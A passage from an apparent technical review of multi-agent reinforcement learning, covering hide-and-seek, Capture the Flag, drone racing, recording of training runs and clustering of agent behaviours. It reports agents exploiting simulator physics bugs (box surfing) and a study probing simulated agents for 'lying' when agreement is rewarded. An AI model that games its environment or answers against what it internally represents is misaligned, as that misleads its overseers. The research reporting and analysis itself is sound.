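Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, and they would not have learned otherwise from the reward. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence against surfing, probably because teams of one or two often had too little time to lock every box.

The progression depended heavily on the set-up, so competition alone doesn't account for the six strategies. When the critic received only what the agents could observe, training with the same computing budget never got past ramp use. Training also failed when each update used a quarter or less of the usual experience. With one agent per side and no walls, only two stages appeared, and in some versions the hiders carried boxes as shields.

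In a variant of hide-and-seek where hiders had to protect food from the seekers, the hiders pushed the still-immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

### Exploits and transfer tests

Box surfing works because the simulator applies the force of an agent's movement action to its body even when the agent isn't touching the ground. If the agent is standing on a box and gripping it, the box moves too. If the force applied only on the ground, surfing would be impossible and the sixth strategy would have no purpose. Hiders also learned to leave the arena behind a shield of boxes, and some agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that the team had not known the environment supported some of the strategies. The simulator's code partly explains these behaviours,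 as it does for the evolved swarms that slid along frictionless walls.

To find out what the hide-and-seek agents had learned beyond the game, Baker and colleagues retrained them on five other tasks and compared them with agents that started from random networks and agents that had first learned to explore by seeking out rarely visited situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at returning to a starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order and placing boxes on marked sites, but slightly worse than the exploring agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight.

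The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents reached the same final level as agents starting from scratch but took slightly longer, even though they had practised building shelters. Agents saved during the first stage, before any of them used tools, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too closely tied to the game to reuse in other tasks. Resetting the last layer of each network before retraining may also have limited how much the earlier training helped.

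### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) combined reinforcement learning with evolution. The agents played a version of the video game Quake III Arena in teams of two. A team scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home while its own flag is safe there. A player tagged by an opponent drops the flag and is sent back to base. The map changed from game to game. Each agent received only its own screen image and made 4,500 decisions in a five-minute game.

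When the only reward was for winning, the agents learned nothing, because one result says too little about 4,500 decisions. Each agent therefore had an internal reward, a table of weights for 13 game events such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or losing a flag. The researchers trained 30 agents in parallel, usually matching those of similar strength as teammates and opponents. Training had two objectives, here slightly simplified:

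$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_{p,t})\right], \qquad J_{\text{outer}}(w_p, \phi_p) = \Pr(\text{agent } p\text{'s team wins}).$$

In the inner objective, $\rho_{p,t}$ is the game event that agent $p$ experiences at step $t$, and $w_p$ is the weight it gives that event. The factor $\gamma$, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over games. Reinforcement learning adjusted the policy $\pi_p$ to increase this objective. Evolution adjusted the weights $w_p$ and the training settings $\phi_p$, such as the learning rate, to make winning more likely.

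An agent that gives a weight of 5 to picking up a flag and 1 to bringing it home may learn to grab flags without bringing them home, which earns plenty of internal reward but loses games. The program regularly compared agents in pairs. If an agent's estimated chance of beating the other fell below a threshold, it copied the stronger agent's network, reward weights and settings. Each copied reward weight or setting then had a 5% chance of being raised or lowered by 20%.

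The researchers gave the agents some guidance by fixing in advance which events were good and which were bad. They randomised only the size of the starting weights, and evolution's 20% changes to those weights could not turn a reward into a penalty. Evolution could adjust how bad it was to lose a flag, but the agents didn't have to discover that it was bad.

After about 450,000 games, the agents won more often than experienced human players on maps new to both. In a tournament with 40 people, pairs of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents. A human paired with an agent had a 5% chance of beating two agents. Agents trained by plain self-play with the game's standard points never reached the level of the strong human players.

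The agents also reacted faster than people, taking 258 milliseconds by one measure compared with 559, and tagged more accurately, hitting with 80% of their tags compared with 48%. To test whether speed explained the results, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (*Capture the Flag*, 2019) trained agents that received all their input 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players still won only 21% of games against them.

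After six hours of practice on one fixed, complicated map, two professional games testers could consistently beat a pair of agents. They drew maps of the routes the agents preferred, then talked to each other to coordinate captures that avoided those routes. The routes were regular enough for the testers to predict and exploit without knowing anything about the agents' networks. When the maps changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games.

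### Racing drones, evading drones and cars

Since then, researchers have increasingly used this kind of training on physical machines. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) rewarded drones for winning races rather than for following a particular line. Overtaking and blocking emerged, and the policies transferred to real drones more reliably than policies trained alone with a reward for progress.

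In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a racing drone in a league, which is self-play with a wider choice of opponents. Three quarters of the time, the drone raced against its own earlier checkpoints. The rest of the time, it raced against policies from a fixed pool of 20, including reckless ones that had never learned to notice other drones. At speeds of up to 22 metres a second, the resulting policy finished all five of its one-on-one races against a five-time Swiss champion. The champion completed only 53% of the distance on average because of crashes. The comparison is not quite even, since the drones received exact positions from a motion-capture system and the pilot flew by video.

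Llanes, Williams and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories and Georgia Tech trained two evading drones to reach a goal guarded by two pursuers with stronger control. Their 2026 robotics conference paper, *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the evaders learned to lure the pursuers into colliding with each other. In simulation, against the harder of two kinds of pursuer, 94% of evaders reached the goal, compared with 11% of evaders trained without pursuers and 79% with an earlier hand-designed method. With four drones on each side, the trained evaders' success rate fell to 54%.

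This tactic came partly from the reward, which gave 30 points for reaching the goal and 10 for each pursuer that collided with another. The reward didn't specify how to cause the collisions, so the evaders learned that in training. In the larger games, for example, they grouped together and encircled the pursuers. Llanes told Sandia Lab News, in *Teaching drones to play tag*, that getting the desired behaviour takes a lot of "reward shaping", meaning decisions about what to reward or penalise and by how much.

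The pursuers also could not adapt to the tactic, because they followed a fixed formula and received no information about each other's positions. The tactic worked in a demonstration with four small real drones, but unlike in simulation, the evaders flew past the pursuers before drawing them together. The demonstration also counted pursuers as colliding when they came within 50 centimetres of each other, compared with 20 in simulation. A follow-up, *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (Llanes, Jensen and Coogan, 2026), combines the learned policies with conventional control to make the flying safer.

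Self-play also produces capable simulated drivers. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites a result in which cars drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, though its own policies did not match this. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a key difficulty is keeping the driving human-like. Cars that train only with copies of themselves need conventions that work with each other, but these may not work with people. Some researchers therefore keep the policies close to recorded human driving, but *TerraZero* points out that this limits what self-play can discover.

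### What the training explains, and what watching misses

Training records can give good evidence about why a behaviour arose. In hide-and-seek, the order of the strategies fits the idea that each one created the need for the next, and changing the arena changed how many appeared. The order alone doesn't prove this, since box surfing might take longer to find. One could test the idea by freezing the hiders' policy before they learn to lock the ramps, then training the seekers for as long as in the original run. If the seekers still learned to surf, the ramp defence did not cause it.

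The Capture the Flag records are unusually helpful because they include the agents' internal rewards. Late in training, the agents defended their home base more often, and their internal penalty for losing a flag also grew. The larger penalty may have caused the extra defending. But a losing agent copied the winner's network and reward weights together, so the larger penalty could also have spread because it happened to come with a good network. Training agents with the penalty held at its earlier value would help show whether the increase caused the defending.

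Other behaviours are ambiguous even in recordings. The Capture the Flag agents often followed their teammates midway through training but mostly stopped later. Jaderberg and colleagues interpret this as a move towards more complementary teamwork, but the agents could also have become less responsive to each other. In hide-and-seek, teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider. Baker and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour, but hiders that ignored each other and locked whatever was nearest might also lock more boxes than one hider could.

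The drone races provide the clearest case. Geles and colleagues also trained four drones together without a league, each with its own network. These drones almost never collided when racing one another, because they had settled on racing lines that happened to fit together. An observer would naturally have concluded that they had learned to avoid other drones, but when each policy raced against copies of itself, race completion fell to about 60%. No amount of footage of the original four could have distinguished the two explanations, but the researchers could test them by changing the partners because they had saved copies of the networks.

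## Recording the training runs with open software

A later analysis may need other records besides the saved networks. If one is missing, the investigator may have to train the agents again, and the new run may not produce the same behaviour, so it is worth deciding before training starts what to save.

### What to save

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the networks' first weights and the agents' starting positions. Saving the seed helps to repeat a run, and training with several seeds shows whether a behaviour is typical. Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, used ten seeds to train agents in simulated social networks to guess a hidden answer. With one of the ten, the agents stopped guessing altogether under several versions of the reward, so a study using only that seed would have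 been explaining an exception.

A seed alone doesn't guarantee an exact repeat of a run. Many recent simulators use JAX, a Python library for fast computing on graphics processors. JAX's developers warned that a change to its random-number generator would produce different values from the same seed, and the change became the default in version 0.5.0. According to JAX's *API compatibility*, exact results can also differ between releases and between types of processor. A tiny difference could decide which of two robots reaches a doorway first and so change the rest of the episode. Investigators should therefore save the trajectories rather than count on regenerating them.

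Analysts also need to know the simulator's version. PettingZoo's *Release Notes* list many small changes to this widely used collection of multi-agent simulations. In January 2024, for example, the developers corrected a simulation in which continuous actions moved agents in a different direction from the matching discrete actions. A policy trained before the correction could steer the wrong way after it. In November 2026, the developers of MOMAland, a related collection, corrected the order of two signals in three environments. One signal means that an episode reached its natural end, and the other means that it was cut off, for instance by a time limit. An analyst who did not know the version could easily confuse the two.

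The record should also include the training settings. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry (2023) found more than a hundred group behaviours in 12 simulated systems, most of them unknown to the systems' builders. Because the settings were recorded, Terry could also list which settings had produced which behaviours.

Without checkpoints, researchers cannot put the trained agents in a new situation, give them new partners or find out when a behaviour first appeared. The spacing of checkpoints matters because behaviour can change quickly. In hide-and-seek, hiders learned to lock the ramps only about 10 million episodes after seekers learned to use them. Training lasted more than 380 million episodes, so 50 evenly spaced checkpoints would have included only one or two from that period. If the agents trained by self-play, their opponents should be saved too.

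Networks that estimate future reward are also worth saving, even if the agents don't need them to act. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for starting positions where teammates' estimates disagree. If two agents share a reward and one's estimate is 100 points while the other's is 20, at least one estimate is wrong. In most of the set-ups tested, the same search methods exposed more failures when they selected for such positions than when they didn't. The method needs the saved networks because trajectories contain the rewards that the agents received but not these estimates.

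Trajectories should include every agent's observations and rewards as well as the states and actions. A team score or a video doesn't include what each agent could observe, so it can't show what the agent was responding to.

A network's internal activity is the numbers it computes between its input and its output. For a network without memory, an investigator can recompute these numbers from the checkpoint and the observations. For a network with memory, the investigator also needs either every observation since the start of the episode or a saved copy of the memory. If the checkpoint is missing, the investigator can study the activity only if someone saved it.

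### A storage budget

Suppose an investigator trains a team of four agents with 20 seeds, saves 50 checkpoints from each run and records 100 episodes of 200 steps with each checkpoint. That makes

$$20 \times 50 \times 100 \times 200 = 20{,}000{,}000 \text{ steps}.$$

If each agent's data come to 100 numbers per step, at four bytes per number, the recordings take

$$20{,}000{,}000 \times 4 \times 100 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 32 \text{ gigabytes},$$

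which fits on an ordinary laptop. The checkpoints add little. A network the size of the rod-carriers', with about 70,000 weights, takes 0.28 megabytes, so 4,000 of them (four agents, 20 seeds, 50 checkpoints) take about 1.1 gigabytes.

Internal activity takes more space. Two layers of 256 units produce 512 numbers per agent per step, or 164 gigabytes in total, so it makes sense to save activity for a few checkpoints and recompute the rest when necessary. Colour camera images at 84 by 84 pixels would take about 1.7 terabytes. Saving the simulator's state and redrawing the images later takes much less space, but it only works if the same version of the simulator still runs.

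This storage budget covers only test episodes recorded from the checkpoints. At the same 1,600 bytes per step for the team, recording a billion steps of training would take 1.6 terabytes for each seed. Recording only test episodes saves space, but agents usually act more randomly during training, so the recordings may not include the accident from which a behaviour grew.

A hundred episodes can also miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of episodes, the chance of not seeing it in 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Recording 300 episodes per checkpoint lowers this to about 5% and raises the storage needed to 96 gigabytes.

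### Choosing the software

PettingZoo provides a common interface, a set of commands for starting an episode, passing in actions and receiving observations and rewards, so an investigator can use one recording program with many simulations. It has one version of the interface for agents that act in turn and another for agents that act at the same time.

JaxMARL offers a similar interface to simulations that run on graphics processors. In *JaxMARL*, Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) measured training up to 12,500 times as fast as with existing tools. At every step, the user's program passes JaxMARL the complete state and the random key, so an investigator who has saved both can return to that moment and change a single action. Some of the simulations are simplified. The combat game, for instance, imitates a well-known test based on StarCraft II without running StarCraft II, so a tactic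 found in one may not exist in the other. Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) built on JaxMARL in *MEAL*, a benchmark for agents that learn a series of tasks.

Most collections of JAX simulations have their own interfaces. In *Jaxnasium*, Ponse, Plaat and Moerland (2026) put 11 of these collections, with more than 300 environments, behind one interface that works for single agents and groups. They also point out that fast simulators usually start a new episode as soon as one ends, so the last observation they return belongs to the next episode. Jaxnasium stores the true final observation separately, and a recording program that doesn't fetch it will save the wrong observation at the end of every trajectory.

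*BenchMARL* (2023) presents a library for training with PyTorch, the main alternative to JAX. The library standardises comparisons between MARL methods, in response to what the paper calls a "reproducibility crisis" in the field.

Swarm researchers often need a simulator that matches particular robots. ARGoS is a common choice. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) describes a study that used it and controlled simulated and real robots through the same interface. Gazebo, another robot simulator, can be slow with large groups because, according to *CAMAR* (2025), it uses graphics processors only for drawing and simulated sensors. VMAS runs its whole simulation on graphics processors, but in two dimensions. *JaxRobotarium* combines fast training with deployment on the Robotarium, a laboratory whose robots outside researchers can use. Pogosim, a newer simulator, is for swarms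 of one kind of small robot.

The following tools were all made for groups of agents or support them directly:

| Software | Job | Latest state |
|---|---|---|
| PettingZoo | Common interface, with some simulations | Version 1.26.1, April 2026 |
| MPE2 | Simple particle simulations that PettingZoo no longer includes | Version 1.0.0, which followed a release candidate of March 2026 |
| JaxMARL | Fast simulations and training | Version 0.2.0 |
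| Jaxnasium | One interface to many JAX simulations | Paper of October 2026 |
| Pogosim | Simulation of swarms of one kind of small robot | Paper of September 2025, with further development planned |

The main libraries for explaining neural networks were not made for groups of agents. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to an output, and Captum offers similar methods for PyTorch networks. To use them on a team, an investigator can treat one agent's policy as a function from its observation to the probability of an action. Explaining a group outcome is slower because the function has to run a whole episode with all the agents.

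TransformerLens gives access to the internal activity of language models, and nnsight does the same for PyTorch networks more generally. Policies trained in JAX would need converting to PyTorch first. For a small policy network, it is usually easier to make the network return its internal activity along with its action.

### A small robot swarm

Pogosim is the natural choice for a swarm of Pogobots, which are cheap, open-design robots about six centimetres across. In *Pogosim*, Cazenille, Macabre and Bredeche (2025) run the same program in the simulator and on the robots, which removes one source of trouble in moving a behaviour between them. The package includes two evolutionary search methods and stores the seed and the other settings in the same file as the results.

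The standard recording contains each robot's position and heading, but users have to add messages and sensor readings as extra columns. The example settings save data only once a second, although the simulation advances in steps of 0.01 seconds and each robot's program typically runs 60 times a second. At top speed, a robot covers 100 millimetres between records, more than one and a half times its width. Such a recording could not show which of two neighbours turned first.

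Recording 100 robots 60 times a second for 50 seconds produces 300,000 rows, or 24 megabytes at 20 numbers per row, so there is little reason to save less often. Starting a new batch of runs deletes earlier result files with the same names, so each batch needs its own folder.

Pogosim doesn't model how long a program takes on the robot's small processor. A neural network that controls the simulated swarm well may be too slow for the real one, so the investigator should time it on a robot before explaining what it does. For other kinds of robot, ARGoS is a reasonable starting point, though its users may have to build their own robot models, as the 2024 study did.

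### A team game with published checkpoints

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game in which teammates gather materials, make tools and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act at the same moment. In others, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a short time. The researchers trained agents with four multi-agent reinforcement learning methods and published checkpoints, so an investigator can start recording without training agents first.

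A single difficulty setting makes the joint tasks stricter without changing the layout of the world, so the investigator can record the same agents in the same world at two difficulty levels and compare their behaviour. The recordings should include the agents' messages, their requests for materials and the time left to finish shared jobs, since the agents observe all of these.

An episode can last 10,000 steps, 50 times as long as in the budget above, which would raise the total to 1.6 terabytes. Cutting the plan to five checkpoints with 20 episodes each brings the total back to 32 gigabytes.

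Published checkpoints from the end of training cannot show when a team began to coordinate. Finding this out requires training again and saving checkpoints more often, which is feasible here because a billion steps take less than two days on one graphics processor. The best trained agents earned only 17.6% of the available reward for coordination after a billion steps on the hardest setting, so an easier setting probably offers more behaviour to explain.

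Tessera and colleagues also published transcripts of teams of language models playing the game. These models had not trained together in the game, and some were available only through their companies' online services, which do not give users access to the models' internal activity.

### OpiniMARL, a simulation built for analysis

OpiniMARL, a social-network simulation by Seier and colleagues, is designed to make some of what happens inside its agents visible. Up to 1,000 agents try to work out whether a hidden answer is 0 or 1, and some receive a noisy private hint. At each of 20 steps, every agent observes its neighbours' latest guesses and then guesses 0, guesses 1 or abstains. A million training steps with 1,000 agents took 35 minutes on one graphics processor, which Seier and colleagues later summarised as "approximately 30 minutes". With 100 agents, a JAX rewrite of an earlier model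 trained 101 times as fast as the original on an ordinary processor.

Each agent's reward at a step is

$$r = \alpha T + (1 - \alpha) C,$$

where $T$ rewards accuracy, $C$ rewards agreement with neighbours and $\alpha$ sets the balance. $T$ is 0.1 for a correct guess, −0.2 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For an agent that guesses, $C$ is the average over its neighbours of 0.1 for each one that made the same guess and −0.2 for each one that did not. For an agent that abstains, $C$ is 0.

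Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, the answer is 1, and nine of an agent's ten neighbours guess 0 while the tenth guesses 1. If the agent guesses 1, it receives 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.17) = −0.116. If it guesses 0, it receives 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.016. The agent therefore receives more by going along with the wrong majority than by guessing correctly or abstaining.

To test for lying, Seier and colleagues froze each trained neural network and added an output that learned to estimate the answer from the network's memory. They call an agent "lying" if its guess contradicts this estimate. When the reward favoured agreement, lying was more common in two large social-media networks than in a network of 37 hunter-gatherers. "Lying" is a strong word for this evidence, because the added output shows that the agent's memory contained information about the answer but not that the agent used it.

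The networks also contain attention weights, which set how much each neighbour's guess contributes to an agent's calculation. Seier and colleagues averaged these over many episodes and compared them with data on 1,000 Bluesky users, where "likes" indicated who paid attention to whom. The match was closest at $\alpha$ = 0.2, which strongly favours agreement. The model matched a network of US Congress members poorly, perhaps because it leaves out political incentives.

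Even a simulation designed for inspection needs careful recording. The program swaps the labels 0 and 1 for randomly chosen agents in each episode, to stop the agents from all settling on the same guess before they have any evidence. If a recording contained the networks' raw outputs but not the swaps, two agents that agreed could appear to disagree.

A large attention weight also doesn't prove that a neighbour changed an agent's guess. Testing this requires changing the neighbour's guess and seeing whether the agent's guess changes too, which is possible with the checkpoint and the full trajectory.

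## Sorting the recordings into distinct behaviours

Thousands of recorded episodes may contain only a handful of distinct group behaviours, and an investigator has to find these before explaining any of them. Usually, an algorithm clusters similar trajectories, then a person watches a few examples from each cluster and names the behaviour. This method produced the taxonomies of evolved swarms.

### Equal rewards from different behaviour

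Groups can earn the same reward in different ways, so reward curves can't replace sorting the recordings. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with three simulated agents that start together, at equal distances from three hills. Each agent earns reward for climbing any of the hills. The group was trained 50 times from different random starts. In two runs that ended with similar total rewards, agent 1 behaved the same way, but agents 0 and 2 went to different places in one run than in the other. Three agents can divide themselves among three hills in 3³ = 27 ways, and the reward doesn't favour any of these.

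Behaviour can also change before the reward does. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest. They compared a run that kept improving with one that stalled. The two earned comparable rewards until training step 9, but from step 6 the model in the better run increasingly used the command that ends a phase of the game, which the other model never learned to use. They found this by passing the transcripts through a separate language model, splitting that model's internal activity into many features with a sparse autoencoder, and using the features to tag what the player was doing. Two runs are too few to show how often such an early sign would appear.

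### How MOHBA groups trajectories

Omidshafiei and colleagues' method, MOHBA (Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer), needs only the recorded states and actions. It works without the rewards, the agents' networks, or any information about which training run a trajectory came from.

MOHBA compresses each trajectory into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the agents' actions from them. Because there are so few numbers, they have to capture what distinguishes one behaviour from another, and similar trajectories tend to get similar numbers.

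One network, the joint encoder, takes the whole trajectory $\tau$ and produces a hidden variable $z$, a list of four or eight numbers that describes the group's behaviour. Another encoder produces a similar list $z_i$ for each agent. A third network receives the state at each step together with $z_i$ and predicts what agent $i$ did. It doesn't receive $z$, so the group's behaviour can affect the prediction only through the agents' own variables. A small fourth network connects the two levels by predicting each $z_i$ from $z$ alone.

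Training adjusts all of these networks to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the recordings:

$$J = \sum_{t,i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid s_t, z_i) \;-\; \beta \left[ \sum_i D\big(q(z_i \mid \tau) \,\|\, p(z_i \mid z)\big) + D\big(q(z \mid \tau) \,\|\, p(z)\big) \right].$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the reconstructed policy, not the agent's real one. The encoders produce the distributions $q$, and the distributions $p$ are the model's priors before it has processed the trajectory. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

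The sum of logarithms rewards accurate reconstruction. If the agents had a few discrete moves, giving the recorded move a probability of 0.9 would contribute −0.11, and giving it 0.5 would contribute −0.69. The sum over $D(q(z_i \mid \tau) \,\|\, p(z_i \mid z))$ penalises agent variables that the group variable fails to predict. If $z$ stands for "everyone goes to the top-left hill", each $z_i$ should match the pattern for an agent that goes there. The last term keeps $z$ close to a mixture of eight bell-shaped distributions, which encourages trajectories to form separate clusters. The weight $\beta$, which was 0.0001 or 0.01, sets how much these two penalties matter relative to accurate reconstruction.

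After training, each trajectory is one point in a space for the group and one point in a space for each agent. In the hill recordings, one cluster in the group space held trajectories from early in the agents' training, before they had learned to settle on a hill. In another, all three agents went to the top-left hill. In a third, agents 0 and 2 preferred the bottom-left hill and agent 1 preferred the right one. Each agent's space had three main clusters.

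Comparing the two levels can show which agent is responsible for a difference. In a simulated cheetah whose front and back legs are separate agents, MOHBA separated a gait with the body arched up from one with the body arched down. The points for the two gaits were close together for the back leg but far apart for the front leg, and the recordings confirmed that only the front leg moved differently. In a four-legged "ant" with one agent per leg, one cluster had middling rewards because one leg walked fairly well while the other three stood still. An investigator who saw only the team's reward might have mistaken this for mediocre coordination among all four legs.

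### Three clusters where four were possible

Omidshafiei and colleagues also designed a game for two agents that move around a plane with two circular regions, A and B. The rewards at each step depend on where both agents are:

| | Agent 1 in A | Agent 1 in B | Agent 1 outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 in A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 0 in B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 0 outside | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

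The researchers trained 50 pairs of agents and recorded 20,000 trajectories. MOHBA found two main behaviours for each agent, going to A and going to B. For the pairs, it found three dominant clusters, (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A), which are the three combinations that earn a reward. If the agents' choices were unrelated, there would also be a fourth group behaviour, (B, B).

The missing cluster shows that the two choices are linked. Suppose the three outcomes were equally common, so that each agent went to B in a third of the runs. If the agents chose independently, both would go to B in about a ninth of the runs, or five or six of the 50. The chance of this never happening would be (8/9)⁵⁰, about 0.3%. A method that sorted each agent's behaviour separately and listed every combination would have missed the link.

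However, the link could come entirely from training. If agent 0 always went to A and agent 1 always went to B, the pair would fit the result perfectly, even if neither agent responded to the other during an episode.

The clusters also show changes during training that would not show up in the reward. In one run, the pair kept switching between two group clusters. The clusters for each individual agent showed that agent 0 had settled on one region while agent 1 kept switching. Agent 0 must have settled on A, since that is the only choice that lets its partner switch regions without losing the reward. Once both agents had arrived, they would therefore have earned the same reward at every step whichever region agent 1 picked.

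### How well it worked

The hill recordings consisted of 25,000 trajectories, or 1.25 million steps. Omidshafiei and colleagues saved them every 200 steps throughout training, so they included both nearly random and skilled behaviour. In about 24% of the trajectories, the agents earned less than half of the highest total reward, compared with about 12% in the two-agent game.

They compared MOHBA with two simpler methods. One was an LSTM, a network with memory, which learned to predict the agents' next actions; they used its final memory as the summary of the trajectory. The other was a "flat" version of MOHBA that had the group variable but no agent variables. The table below gives the action error and the spread for each method, and lower is better for both. The action error measures how far the predicted actions were from the recorded ones. To calculate the spread, they used an algorithm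 to sort each method's summaries into 16 clusters, then took the average distance between a trajectory and the mean trajectory of its cluster.

| Method | Action error, hills | Action error, two-agent game | Spread, hills | Spread, two-agent game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Flat version | 6.9 | 5.0 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MOHBA | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

MOHBA reconstructed actions best, but the flat version grouped trajectories just as well. The flat version also revealed the three clusters in the two-agent game, which the LSTM did not. Part of MOHBA's advantage in reconstruction may come from having more numbers, since it has a list of numbers for each agent and the flat version has one list for the whole team. An investigator who only wants to sort episodes could therefore use the flat version, but the agent variables are worth adding to find out which agent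 changed.

### Four checkpoints from hide-and-seek

To test MOHBA on agents that somebody else had trained, Omidshafiei and colleagues used four of OpenAI's published hide-and-seek checkpoints, which OpenAI's researchers had labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". Omidshafiei and colleagues recorded 100 episodes with each checkpoint, always with two hiders and two seekers. They then shuffled all 400 episodes together and trained MOHBA on them without the labels.

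When they coloured the resulting points by label, the clusters matched the four labels well, both for the group and for the individual agents. The seekers' running and chasing was especially distinct. Ramp defence was slightly closer to fort building than to ramp use, even though it appeared straight after ramp use in training. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that this is because fort building and ramp defence both make it hard for the seekers to find the hiders. If so, MOHBA grouped the episodes by what happened in them, and the distance between clusters does not show how far apart in training the strategies appeared.

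The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because each label belonged to only one checkpoint. Any habit peculiar to a checkpoint, such as its way of turning, would also help separate its episodes from the others. A stricter test would be to add fort-building checkpoints from another training run and check whether their episodes fall in the same cluster as the original fort-building episodes. The comparison was also made by eye, without a score for how well the clusters and labels agreed.

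### Thirty-two behaviours in Capture the Flag

In their study of Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues sorted short stretches of play rather than whole games. Their method for compressing the recordings had no separate level for each agent, like the flat version of MOHBA, but it also used the activity inside the agents' networks. This gave them 32 behaviour clusters, some of which they could name after watching examples. The named behaviours included following a teammate, defending the home base and waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear.

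Counting how often each behaviour occurred at different points in training showed that teammate following rose and then fell, while home defence increased. Clusters of whole games could hardly have shown these changes, because a single game contains a mix of behaviours.

The clustering could have produced part of the fall in following. If the agents began to follow at a greater distance, the algorithm might have put those stretches of play in a different cluster. An investigator with saved trajectories could check this by measuring directly how often one agent takes the same route as its teammate a few seconds later.

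### Choosing what to compare

As with evolved swarms, the features that the algorithm compares partly determine which behaviours it finds. Even when a network learns its own summary, people choose the network's inputs. For example, MOHBA receives an identification number for each agent, so it treats (A, B) and (B, A) as different behaviours. Someone who only wants to know whether the agents split up would count these as one behaviour, giving the game two clusters instead of three.

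How a network learns its summary matters too. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a library for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, trains a network to identify which pair of agents produced a trajectory, then plots the network's internal summaries. The network can use any difference between the pairs to identify them, so separate groups in the plot don't necessarily mean that the pairs use different tactics. *JaxAHT* also tests how well a partner trained for one teammate performs with each of the others. If the partner does badly with a different teammate, the difference between the two teammates matters for the task.

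The time window can be an episode, a few seconds or a single step. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns each step of a single agent's trajectory to a behaviour, so it can show when the agent switches behaviours. A short window suits brief tactics but can cut a slow manoeuvre into pieces that look unrelated.

Dynamic time warping is a common technique for comparing trajectories of different lengths. It stretches or compresses their timing to find the best match, so the same route driven at half speed counts as nearly the same behaviour. This is often useful, but it is risky for group behaviour because a robot that pauses to let another through may look much like one that doesn't.

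The number of clusters is usually the hardest choice. *Learning from the Test* (2026) used dynamic time warping to compare trajectories in which single agents failed, then repeatedly merged the two most similar clusters until the closest pair was further apart than a cut-off distance. The number of behaviours always fell as the cut-off rose, but in a simulated walking robot, hundreds remained even at the highest of three cut-offs. The spread in MOHBA's table also depends on the number of clusters. On the hill recordings, it fell from 0.46 with four clusters to 0.31 with eight and 0.17 with 16, so choosing the number with the lowest spread would favour ever more clusters.

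The silhouette score is a better guide. If $a$ is a trajectory's average distance from the others in its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster, its score is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, the score is 0.6. A score near 0 means the trajectory lies between two clusters, and a negative score means it is probably in the wrong one. The analyst averages the scores over all trajectories and compares the averages for different numbers of clusters.

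The number of clusters with the best average silhouette isn't necessarily the one to use. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined the silhouette with two other measures to sort players' behaviour in public-good games, where each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. The combined score was highest for five clusters and nearly as high for four and six. The study used six, with the scores as guidance. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the agent that explored least sometimes had competitive clustering scores, perhaps because its network represented situations too narrowly. Neat clusters can therefore be a sign of poor data or a poor summary of the data.

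Finding more clusters than expected isn't necessarily a mistake either. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method found 12 behaviours in a simulated arm where the researchers had labelled six, because it split each labelled behaviour by whether the elbow pointed up or down. The right count depends on whether the elbow's direction matters to the person asking.

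### Checking the clusters

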